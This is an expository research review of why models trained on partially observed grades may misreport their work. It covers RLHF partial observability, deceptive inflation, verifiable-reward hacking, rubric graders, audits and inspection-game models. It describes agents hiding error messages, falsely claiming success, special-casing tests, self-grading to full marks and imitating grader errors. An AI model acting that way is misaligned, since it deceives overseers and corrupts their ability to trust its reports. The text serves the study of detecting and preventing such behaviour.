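# Honest reporting when the grader sees only part of the work, in RLHF, coding and agentic training

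## What the grader sees and why a false report can pay

Honest reporting means that a model's account of its work matches what the model did, found and knows. Developers train language models partly by grading their answers and making high-scoring behaviour more common. The model usually has more information about the work than the grader does. After a long task, it has the whole history of its actions, while the grader may have only a final message and a folder of files. When the grader cannot tell a good result from one that only looks good, a false or incomplete report can score higher than a true one.

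The model in training is called a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. The grader is the person, other model or program that scores the output. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes the ground-truth reward, which would measure exactly what the developers want, from the proxy reward, which they can compute and which training uses.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a method that samples 16 answers to each question and calculates an "advantage" for each by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The formula uses only the rewards, not whether an answer is true or why it scored well.

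### Three sources of reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train its InstructGPT models. Contractors wrote sample answers, and the developers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The developers used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The difference between two responses' scores represents the log odds that a person would prefer one to the other. The developers then trained the policy, which started as the fine-tuned model, to produce responses with higher scores.

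The reward model's input is text, so a response that mentions a source check gets the same score whether or not the check took place. Human raters are often in the same position. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that ChatGPT users rate answers without seeing the web pages that the model read. This is partial observability, which means the grader sees only some of the facts that determine how good the work is. In the paper's running example, an assistant tries to install software, fails, and sends the error message where the rater never sees it, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. The same problem arose before chatbots in OpenAI's *learning from human preferences*, where a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold it.

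Developers sometimes limit what the grader sees on purpose. DeepSeek-AI's reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning before it. Its reward model for safety scored both the reasoning and the summary.

For mathematics and code, a program can often do the grading. Its score is called a verifiable reward, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes training on such rewards as the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. DeepSeek-AI checked maths answers against known results and ran submitted code on a fixed set of test cases. It did not use learned reward models for these tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, where work gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

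Software repair tasks apply the same idea to whole projects. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, built tasks from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Each task starts from the code as it was before the fix, and a test script marks the policy's repair as pass or fail. The team kept a script only if it failed on the broken code and passed on the repaired code.

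A test script checks only the final code. A policy that found the original fix online, or wrote code that handles only the tested inputs, gets the same pass as one that worked out the solution itself. The script doesn't check the policy's description of its work. The pressure on the report therefore differs from that in RLHF, because the tests reward the shortcut rather than the false statement about it, and they leave that statement uncorrected.

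Agents are models that use tools, such as a terminal, a browser or an email account, over many steps. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), the agent gets one reward between 0 and 1 after its last turn. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that a single score for a long run makes it hard to tell which tool call helped. A single score doesn't separate good statements from bad ones either, so if a run ends with a high score, training reinforces a misleading sentence in the middle of it along with the useful work.

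Many long tasks have no test script, so developers write a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria in plain language, and have another model judge each one. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied graders on tasks that take a junior investment banker five hours on average, with a median of 104 criteria per task. The graders differed in what they could see. AutoRubric read the log of the agent's actions but could not open the spreadsheets and slides. Archipelago compared the files before and after the run and read text extracted from the changed documents. Their own grader, Gandalf, opened the files themselves inside the agent's working environment.

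What a grader needs to see depends on the task. On the banking tasks, Archipelago, Gandalf and AutoRubric each disagreed with the human experts on 9% to 11% of criteria. On personal-assistant tasks, where the question is often whether a message really went out, Archipelago's error rate rose to 21.8%, against 5.3% for Gandalf and 7.6% for AutoRubric.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a savings report. The agent replies "Done—report updated." The log behind that reply contains 51 events. The saved report lists Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data the agent retrieved shows $1,832.48. A grader that sees only the reply or only the saved report can't find the error, because finding it requires comparing the report with the account data.

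The same team measured how much access matters. They took 637 pairs of runs, one of each pair with a planted fault and the other clean:

- A grader that read only the final reply flagged 51% of the faulty runs and 68% of the clean ones, which is worse than tossing a coin.
- The same grader with the full log flagged 84% and 13%.
- The team's own system, which checks each claim against both the log and the final state of the environment, flagged 97% and 2%.

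Giving the grader more to read was not enough on its own. When the planted fault was a mismatch between the agent's claims and the final state, the grader with the full log flagged clean runs far more often than faulty ones. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) adds that a reward computed from an inaccurate log gives credit for work that never happened.

Even a grader with full access may not use it. The Qwen Team found that its evaluator agents often read code without running it. They sometimes explained away failing tests or repaired the code before grading it.

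| Pipeline | What the policy has access to | What the grader gets | A misreport that can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters and reward models | Its reasoning, the pages it read, tool outputs | The prompt and the response, sometimes only a summary | "I checked the sources," when it checked none |
| Automatic tests for code | The code, every command and its output | The final code, run against the tests | "I fixed the bug," when the code handles only the tested inputs |
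| End-of-task grading of agents | Hours of actions and results | Some mix of closing message, files and log | "Done," when a step failed or a saved figure is wrong |

### Mistakes, hacks, misreports and lies

Four different things can lie behind a bad report, and a coding agent that announces a repaired bug can illustrate all of them.

Suppose the agent ran the tests and they passed, but the bug remains in a case that no test covers. The agent reported what it found, so its incorrect claim about the code is an honest mistake.

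An agent is reward hacking if it writes code that only returns the expected answers for the tested inputs. The term also covers other mechanisms, from exploiting a learned reward model to tampering with the test environment, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining them into a single rate. An agent that hacks the reward can still report honestly if it openly describes its special-cased code.

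If the agent describes the special-cased code as a proper repair, it has made a misreport, which is a statement or omission, intentional or not, that gives a false picture of what the agent did, found or knows.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the listener accept it as true. They first give the model a prompt that pressures it to state a falsehood, then measure its belief by asking about the same fact several times in a neutral way and checking that the answers agree. Among the 27 models whose training they compared, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest (rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60), so accuracy is a poor measure of honesty. Their method works for stable public facts, such as a poverty rate, but is harder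 to apply to what an agent believed about a test run three hours earlier. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

Targeting only lies is also too narrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, lying requires a statement, so nobody can lie by omission. But a report that leaves out the one failing test misleads its reader just as much as a lie would. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts misleading outputs into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", meaning true statements whose framing misleads. All 50 benchmarks it surveyed test for fabrication, but only nine test for omission and three touch on distortion.

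### How the false claim comes out ahead

Training can favour misreports without the model intending anything. It strengthens whatever scored well, so if reassuring sentences score well, they become more common. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a policy that learns to write "I have ensured safety" because the rubric mentions safety, without doing the reasoning behind it. Shi and colleagues would call such an output strategic only with evidence that the model has an objective, represents misleading the reader as serving it, and chose the output on that basis. The sentence alone is not enough evidence, because a model could write the same words with or without such a strategy.

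Grading rules can also leave honesty unrewarded. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes tests that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) analyses a more extreme case, in which a policy scores its own answer and receives that score as reward. Whenever the answer is less than perfect, the policy gets more reward by giving itself full marks than by scoring honestly.

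In a hypothetical example, an agent that has failed a task gets a reward of 0.2 for admitting it. If it falsely claims success, it gets 1 if the grader misses the lie and 0 if the grader notices, which happens 30% of the time. The average reward for the false claim is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, three and a half times the reward for admitting the failure.

Under DeepSeek-AI's formula, that gap changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model fails one task 16 times, admitting failure 6 times and claiming success 10 times, and the grader catches 3 of the false claims. The average reward is 0.51. The seven uncaught claims get an advantage of +1.12, the three caught claims −1.18, and the six admissions −0.72. Training therefore makes admissions rarer, while the false claims have a positive advantage on average.

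There are two ways to reverse the ranking. Spot checks can raise *q*, the share of false claims the grader notices, and disclosure rewards can raise *a*, the amount an admission earns. The admission wins when *a* is greater than 1 − *q*. An admission that earns 0.2 wins only if the grader notices more than 80% of false claims. If the grader notices 30%, the admission must earn more than 0.7.

The detection rates from Sanayei and colleagues give a rough sense of how hard the 80% is to reach, though they cover many kinds of fault besides false claims of success. A grader that read only the reply caught 51% of faults. At that rate, a false claim would be worth 0.49 and still beat the admission. The same grader caught 84% when it had the full log, which would make a false claim worth 0.16, less than the admission. False alarms also matter, because a grader that flags 68% of clean runs would give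 a true claim of success an average reward of only 0.32, less than it would give a false one.

Raising the reward for admitting failure creates a different problem, because the agent can also collect that reward on tasks it could have solved. Suppose an admission now earns 0.75. The agent could complete another task 60% of the time, but working on it reduces the reward by 0.2, perhaps through a penalty on long runs. If the agent tries, and admits failure when it happens, it earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average. If it immediately reports that the task was too hard, it earns 0.75, so the higher reward for admissions encourages a false one. At the old rate of 0.2, trying would earn 0.48 on average and giving up would earn 0.2.

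### What each kind of evidence can establish

The invented numbers show only that the incentive can exist. Four kinds of evidence bear on how strong it is in practice and what weakens it.

With mathematical models, researchers can prove that a given blind spot rewards misreports under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Lang and colleagues, for instance, assume that raters choose between options with a fixed pattern of random error. They acknowledge that real people do not behave this way, but defend the assumption as optimistic because real raters could easily do worse.

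Training experiments can show cause and effect. If researchers change only the reward and the reports change, the reward is the likely reason. This doesn't establish that the same would happen in a much larger model trained on a mixture of thousands of tasks. The studies of graders by Dücker, Sanayei and their colleagues measured how often graders err but trained no agents on the grades, so they don't show how those errors affect agents' reports.

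In a staged test, researchers put a finished model in a situation where it can hide a failure, and they know the right answer because they built the situation. The test can show that the model misreports under those conditions, but not which part of training caused this or how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. A model that recognises the test may also behave differently.

Laboratories' own records are the most relevant evidence because they cover real training runs and real users. But each laboratory chooses what to publish, and there is rarely a comparison run without the suspected cause. Rates from different laboratories are hard to compare unless each laboratory states what it counted, how it judged a case and whether the behaviour persisted once the loophole was closed, as *EvalSafetyGap* recommends for reward hacking. The records also contain only the misreports that somebody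 noticed, a weakness they share with the grader.

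## Mathematical models of how partial observation rewards misreporting

The agent that falsely claimed success did better because the invented detection rate was low. A mathematical model can replace that rate by describing what the grader sees, what the grader infers from it, and how the grader's choices affect training. Lang and colleagues built such a model for RLHF.

### From the true return to the observed return

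These models describe a task as a sequence of states. A state contains every relevant fact about the world at one moment, such as which packages are installed on a computer and whether an error has occurred. Each state has a reward, and the true return, G, is the total reward over a run. The developers want to maximise J, the average of G over the runs that a policy produces.

Developers can't write G down, so RLHF infers it from people's choices. Suppose that a person sees everything in two runs and picks the better one with some random error:

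Probability of choosing run 1 = σ(β × (G(run 1) − G(run 2)))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and β determines how reliably the person picks the better run. Because σ can be inverted, developers with enough comparisons can work out the difference in return between any two runs, which gives them G up to an additive constant. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, so with full observation the person's choices are enough to find the best policy.

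Now suppose the person sees only an observation of each state, such as the lines of a log file. Two different runs can leave the same log. The person fills the gap with a belief, B, which assigns a probability to each run that might lie behind the log. The person then values the log at the average of G under that belief. This average is the observed return, G_obs:

G_obs(run) = the sum, over every run′ that the person considers possible, of B(run′ given the log) × G(run′)

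The person chooses between logs by the same logistic rule, with G_obs in place of G. Standard RLHF treats these choices as comparisons between the runs themselves, so it recovers G_obs and uses it as the true return. The policy then maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs, rather than J, which the developers wanted it to maximise. Lang and colleagues prove this for unlimited comparison data and deterministic observations, where a given state always produces the same log line. Their argument also covers direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

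### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The difference between G_obs and G is the person's error about a run. It is an overestimation error if G_obs is higher and an underestimation error if G is higher. Averaged over a policy's runs, the overestimation error is E⁺ and the underestimation error is E⁻.

Both definitions of bad behaviour compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best:

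- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs than the reference. It looks better, and people overrate it more.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower J than the reference. People underrate it less, but it does worse work.

Overjustification can be harmful even though it gives people more accurate information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

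The central result, Theorem 4.5, concerns deterministic observations. Compared with a policy that maximises J but not J_obs, a policy that maximises J_obs but not J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. A run can't have both kinds of error at once, so its overestimation error minus its underestimation error always equals G_obs − G. The averages follow the same rule:

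E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J

Moving from the truly best policy to the one RLHF prefers raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side grows. The left-hand side must grow too, so E⁺ must rise or E⁻ must fall. If E⁺ rises, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because J_obs has also risen. If E⁻ falls, it meets the definition of overjustification, because J has also fallen.

The theorem assumes optimal policies, which real training never quite reaches, but the same argument works for any two policies where one has a higher J_obs and a lower J. It therefore applies to training that stops early, provided the training has made the work look better but become worse. Developers can't use the theorem to determine whether that has happened, and it has no implications when the best-looking policy is also the best one.

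A misleading policy is not always bad either. In one small example, RLHF selects an action that is better than it looks, while the best action goes unused because people can't distinguish it from a terrible one. In another, RLHF selects the best available action, but people overrate it. The incentive to shape what people believe can also extend to events outside the policy's control. In a third example, a policy gives up reward to conceal an unlucky start or to prove that it had a lucky one.

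### The software installer in numbers

The paper's appendix assigns payoffs to the example of the assistant that hides an error message. The assistant first installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The CUDA installation succeeds with probability *p* and earns 10 points if it does. A visible failure loses 5 points.

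The agent can also add a short instruction that discards error messages. A successful installation then leaves the same log as before, but a failed one leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure lowers the reward by 5 + *r*, where *r* measures how much the human dislikes the hiding.

A log that mentions only the drivers therefore has two possible explanations. The agent may have stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a total of −4 − *r*. The human's suspicion, p_hide, is the probability they give to the hidden failure. They value the log at:

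(1 − p_hide) × 1 + p_hide × (−4 − *r*) = 1 − p_hide × (5 + *r*)

A run with a visible failure is worth −4. Hiding the failure earns more as long as the human values the silent log at more than −4, which happens when p_hide is below 5/(5 + *r*). If *r* is 1, hiding keeps its advantage until the human is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. If *r* is 5, the threshold is 50%.

The table applies the paper's formulas to two cases with *r* = 1. In the first, CUDA installs half the time and the human's suspicion is 50%. In the second, CUDA installs 10% of the time and the suspicion is 90%.

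| After installing the drivers, the agent... | J, first case | J_obs, first case | J, second case | J_obs, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, an attempt with normal logging would serve the human best, but RLHF selects the attempt with hidden errors because it appears to be worth 4.5. The gap of 1.5 between its J_obs and its J is the overestimation error, so this is deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues also ran the whole process with a simulated human, fitting a reward model to the human's choices and then computing the best policy for that reward model. As they varied the suspicion and the penalty, the best policy switched from hiding errors to normal logging exactly where the formula predicts.

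More suspicion solves the problem only when CUDA is worth trying, which requires *p* above 1/3. In the second case, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But the human now thinks the resulting log probably hides a failure and values it at −4.4. Trying CUDA with normal logging looks better, at −2.5, although it fails nine times out of ten. RLHF selects this attempt because the log would show any failure, so the human doesn't suspect a hidden one. This overjustification lowers the true return from 1 to −2.5.

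Less suspicion wouldn't help in the second case, because below the 83% threshold RLHF selects the attempt with hidden errors. It never selects stopping, because when the attempt with hidden errors fails, it leaves the same log as stopping, and when it works, the log shows a success. Whenever *p* is between 0 and 1/3, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the best policy.

In a companion example, trusting a silent log can also reward the wrong behavior. The agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Normal logging records nothing when NumPy installs successfully, so a silent log could mean that NumPy is there or that the agent never tried to install it. The agent can prove success with verbose logging, but the human dislikes the clutter. Suppose installation has a 50% chance of success and the clutter penalty is 1. If the human thinks a silent log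 has more than a 30% chance of meaning success, RLHF selects a policy that skips NumPy and gets credit for installing it anyway. If the human thinks the chance is lower than 30%, RLHF selects verbose logging, so it never selects the quiet installation that the human wants.

### How much depends on the human's belief

These examples keep the human's belief fixed while the policy changes. Suppose the agent always tries CUDA and always hides errors. A log that mentions only the drivers then always means a hidden failure. A human who knew this would set p_hide to 1, and the agent would no longer benefit from hiding errors. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if the human knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it, J_obs equals J and the incentive to mislead disappears.

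They call this case unrealistic, and raters would also have to revise their beliefs every time training changed the policy. Experience might not keep them suspicious for long. An agent that always tries CUDA with normal logging never leaves a silent log, so nothing would remind raters what a silent log used to mean. If their suspicion faded below the threshold, hiding would again increase the agent's reward.

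Raters can't always fix the problem by choosing more cleverly, either. In one example with three actions, the best action usually leads to an outcome that looks identical to the result of a mediocre action, but it occasionally leads to a visibly different outcome, which the third action always produces. No rule for choosing between the two observations ranks the best action first, because favouring the shared appearance rewards the mediocre action, which produces it every time, and favouring the other outcome rewards the third action.

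The model's most important assumption for honest reporting is that what the human sees depends on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. The installer can therefore suppress a line in a log, but it can't write "CUDA installed successfully." Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out the case of a system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the value is rising.

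If the model's state included the agent's latest message, the theorem would apply to written claims. But B would then have to specify how much the human believes each possible claim, and the results would depend heavily on that choice. The model therefore explains concealment more reliably than false statements.

### When the developers know about the blind spot

Standard RLHF fails here partly because it ignores the blind spot. Suppose the developers know B exactly and include it in the training formula. The choices then reveal how much the human values each log, and the developers look for a return function that would produce those values. Theorem 5.2 describes every return function that fits:

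G + G′ + a constant

G′ can be any return function that averages to zero under the human's belief for every possible log and that comes from adding up rewards for individual states. In linear algebra terms, G′ lies in the kernel of B and in the image of the map from rewards to returns. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such functions the ambiguity. If the set contains only zero, the choices determine G up to a constant. Otherwise, several return functions fit the choices perfectly, and more comparisons won't distinguish them.

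The CUDA example has this problem. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the human thinks the two cases are equally likely and values each at 10. They would make the same choices if they valued success with suppressed errors at 30 and success with normal logging at −10, because the average is still 10. A policy trained on the second pair of values would suppress errors, even though the developers had modelled the human correctly. The NumPy example has no ambiguity. Only two runs could produce the silent log: stopping after Python and a quiet success. The human's choices about the other logs determine the value of stopping after Python, because every state in that run also appears in runs that the human can identify. The value of a quiet success can then be worked out from the average value of the silent log.

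A small test with the simulated human covered two settings of each example. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while training that allowed for the blind spots found it in three. It failed in the first case in the table, where the policy kept hiding errors. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second case to luck, because ambiguity remains under their theory but training happened to land on a harmless return function. The clear support for the method therefore comes from the two NumPy settings, but the researchers had written the human's beliefs themselves in those settings.

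With real people, developers would have to estimate B. Theorem 5.4 shows that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred return. But beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex environment. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them. Where ambiguity remains, allowing for the blind spot can produce worse results than ignoring it. In one of their examples, some return functions that fit the choices lead to worse policies than standard RLHF would.

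### Automatic checkers

When a program does the grading, no human belief is involved, but the program can still miss errors because a test suite covers only some inputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this case in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the paper's model, the checker accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, called hacks. The model doesn't separate the work from the report on it, but it applies to reports when the response being checked is itself a claim and the checker accepts some false claims.

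Training raises the acceptance rate, which includes both correct responses and hacks. The rate of correct responses equals the acceptance rate times the share of accepted responses that aren't hacks. Suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the hacked share rises from 20% to 50%. The average reward rises by a third, but the rate of correct responses falls from 48% to 40%. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while correctness falls exactly when, at some point in training, the growing hacked share lowers the rate of correct responses by more than growing acceptance raises it.

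The hacked share of responses can grow even though the checker gives hacks and correct responses the same reward. All responses depend on the same model parameters, so an update that makes one response more likely also affects others. Moya and colleagues split this effect into two parts, hack bias and leakage. Hack bias arises because hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so common hacks tend to become more common. Leakage depends on whether the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses, and it can add to hack bias or counteract it. In the simplest case, with one prompt and one response of each kind, the hacked share grows whenever the hack is more likely than the correct response.

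They tested the theory on contextual bandits, which are simple learning problems where the policy makes one choice per prompt and gets one reward. Each of eight prompts had 16 correct responses, 16 hacks and 16 responses that the checker rejected. The policy started with an acceptance rate of two-thirds, and the outcome depended on the initial hacked share:

- At 10%, acceptance and correctness both rose.
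- At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell while acceptance kept rising.
- At 50%, correctness fell throughout.

With the initial hacked share held at 30%, changing only the features of the rejected responses could make correctness start falling early in training or keep it rising throughout. A developer who knew the hacked share therefore couldn't predict from it alone whether correctness would fall.

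### What the training record leaves out

Moya and colleagues prove that, without further information, developers can't find the hacks from the record of training, even though it includes every prompt, response, reward and update. Two worlds could have the same checker, but in one every accepted response is correct and in the other some are hacks. If training starts from the same model with the same random choices, the first response is the same in both worlds, and so are its reward and the update that follows. The second response is therefore also the same, and so on to the end. Since the records are identical, a monitor that reads only the record raises an alarm equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

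Knowing that some hacks exist doesn't help to identify them. For any accepted response, there is a possible world in which the monitor's verdict is wrong at least half the time. By the same reasoning, no adjustment is guaranteed to reduce hacks, because an adjustment that reduces hacks in one world reduces correct responses in the world where the labels "correct" and "hack" are swapped on the accepted responses.

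This result assumes that the monitor has no independent idea of what counts as correct. Moya and colleagues say that knowledge of the task can rule out some of the possible worlds, and that their proof doesn't apply if it rules out the ones they use. An engineer who reads a function and sees that it only returns the expected test outputs has such knowledge. Without it, even a confession such as "I special-cased the tests" would be useless, because the response looks the same whether or not the statement is true. The monitor must already have some reason to trust confessions.

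Audits supply the missing information by revealing whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to adjust each training update so that audited hacks become less likely. On its own, this adjustment can also make correct responses less likely if they share features with the hacks, as happened early in one bandit experiment. They therefore remove the part of the adjustment that would change how fast acceptance grows, so any fall in hacks must come with a rise in correct responses.

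The bandit experiments varied the share of accepted responses that auditors could check, from none to all. Correct responses, hacks and rejected responses each started with a probability of one-third. Without audits, the probability of hacks rose above one-third. Greater coverage lowered their final probability, and with enough coverage it ended below one-third.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With audits of every accepted response, 97.2% were correct, and with audits of a random quarter, 95.2% were.

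The small loss from auditing only a quarter may be partly due to random selection. The bandit experiment used a fixed set of audited responses, so some hacks could never be audited. If every accepted response has a known chance of selection, developers can give more weight to the ones they check and estimate the effect of all hacks correctly on average, but the estimate is noisy when audits are rare. The theorem behind the method also assumes that auditors make no mistakes and that the audited set includes every hack the policy might produce, although Moya and colleagues show that partial coverage can be enough if the audited hacks are similar enough to the others. The researchers designed the digit task to make hacking easy, so its figures show that the mechanism works in a real language model but don't measure how common it is.

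### Rewarding true answers and rewarding honest ones

An auditor can establish whether an answer is correct, but honesty depends on what the model believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train a capable system to report its beliefs about facts that the questioner can't observe. It models this as a causal influence diagram, a graph that connects facts, decisions and rewards and shows what information is available for each decision. An answer is truthful if it matches the fact, and honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable.

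This definition doesn't account for confidence. An agent that is 51% sure an installation worked and one that is 99% sure both count as honest if they say "It worked." The theory therefore can't be used to identify reports that mislead by leaving out doubt.

Developers usually can't see a model's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly. But if they can check the facts, rewarding truth also rewards honesty. Suppose a true answer earns 1 and a false one earns 0. An agent that is 70% sure an installation failed expects 0.7 from reporting failure and 0.3 from reporting success. Reporting what it believes therefore has the higher expected reward, even if the belief turns out to be wrong. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the agent's information settles the question and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

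Random grading errors do not necessarily change the incentive. If the grader reverses its verdict at random 10% of the time, reporting failure still earns 0.66 on average and reporting success earns 0.34. Predictable errors can reverse the incentive, for example if the grader assumes that any installation without an error message succeeded. When the log shows no error, the same agent then earns 1 for reporting success and 0 for reporting failure, even though it considers failure more likely.

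Friedl and colleagues call a grading error learnable when the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the grader's verdict. They call an agent "robustly capable" if it chooses the reward-maximising policy under every change to the environment. By Theorem 5.1, if the grader makes learnable errors during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because it gives the answer that the grader believes. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator.

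Part of this result follows from the definitions, since an agent that maximises agreement with the grader will agree with the grader. It is less obvious that the agent's false answers contradict its own best guess. For this, Friedl and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent this capable must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment.

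That step assumes that the agent makes a single decision, which affects nothing except the reward. This assumption suits a system that answers questions about the weather, but not an agent that changes files for three hours and then describes what it did, because its earlier actions create both the facts and the evidence that the grader sees. Real models also fall short of optimal behaviour. A model that hasn't learned the grader's habits gains nothing from them, and it may report its best guess because that usually scores well.

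Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the grader makes no errors during training. Suppose an engineer correctly labels every piece of code in the training set as working or faulty, but would miss subtle bugs in harder code. A policy could learn to say either whether the code works or what the engineer would conclude. Both policies earn full reward in training and differ only on the harder code. If the training method selects only for reward, it may produce the policy that imitates the engineer.

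This theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty, but doesn't show that training will fail or how likely failure is. It also doesn't apply if the training method favours direct answers over imitation, for instance because they are easier to learn, or if developers can use information about the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. But more labelled code of the same difficulty won't help, because both policies fit it equally well. To distinguish the policies, developers need examples that the engineer would get wrong and whose true labels they know from another source. Even then, a policy could learn to predict that source instead.

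## Mathematical models of audits, penalties and paid reports

An audit can reveal what the grader missed, but it takes time or money, so developers have to decide how much of the work to audit, how heavily to penalise what they find and how much to reward an honest report. Economists have long studied the same decisions in law enforcement and lending.

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) treats crime as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Raising the chance of conviction deters people but requires more spending on police and courts. Becker therefore looked for the mix of detection and punishment that minimises the total loss to society, which can mean leaving some offences unpunished.

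In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification, one party to a contract privately observes an outcome and reports it, the other can check it only at a cost, and the contract specifies which reports trigger a check. In 1994, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell modeled self-reporting by offenders. If offenders face a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine, the authorities can offer a fine of just under $100 to anyone who comes forward. Deterrence stays about the same, and the authorities no longer have to find the people who report themselves.

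*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to language models without assuming that the models reason about their rewards.

### When the auditor has incentives too

Agarwal and colleagues model two systems that train together, a solver that produces answers and an auditor that decides whether to inspect them. The solver receives r_A if it behaves well or is not audited, and a lower amount, r_M, if an audit finds misbehaviour. Misbehaving also earns it Ω, which stands for everything else in training that favours bad answers, such as raters who prefer a confident guess to an admission of doubt. The auditor earns r_catch when it finds misbehaviour. It loses r_audit for every audit, and a further r_fp if the audited answer was good.

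Let p_align be the probability that the solver behaves well and p_audit the probability of an audit. Each side then has a simple comparison to make:

- Misbehaving pays if Ω > p_audit × (r_A − r_M).
- Auditing pays if (1 − p_align) × r_catch > p_align × r_fp + r_audit.

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the solver always behaved well, audits would only cost money and the auditor would stop. The solver would then gain by misbehaving, the auditor would gain by auditing again, and the solver would gain by behaving well again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, where both sides randomise and each side's frequencies leave the other indifferent between its two options. Turning the two comparisons into equations gives:

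p_audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

p_align = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

Suppose r_A = 1, r_M = −1, Ω = 0.5, r_catch = 1, r_fp = 0.2 and r_audit = 0.1. The auditor then inspects 0.5/2 = 25% of answers, and the solver behaves well 0.9/1.2 = 75% of the time. Unaudited bad answers make up 0.25 × 0.75 = 18.8% of the total.

Suppose the developers increase the penalty by lowering r_M to −3. The audit rate falls to 0.5/4 = 12.5%, but the solver still behaves well 75% of the time, because r_M doesn't appear in the formula for p_align. Unaudited bad answers rise to 21.9% of all answers. The heavier penalty initially deters the solver, so the auditor has less to find and audits less, until misbehaviour is as tempting as before. To improve the solver's behaviour in equilibrium, the developers have to change the auditor's rewards. For example, doubling r_catch to 2 raises p_align to 86%.

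Agarwal and colleagues credit this "paradox of penalties" to earlier work on inspection games. They also cite laboratory experiments in which heavier punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. Systems in training may not reach the equilibrium either, because policies that change in small steps don't generally converge to it. The researchers therefore adjust the rewards during training, and also tried this on a pair of coding models.

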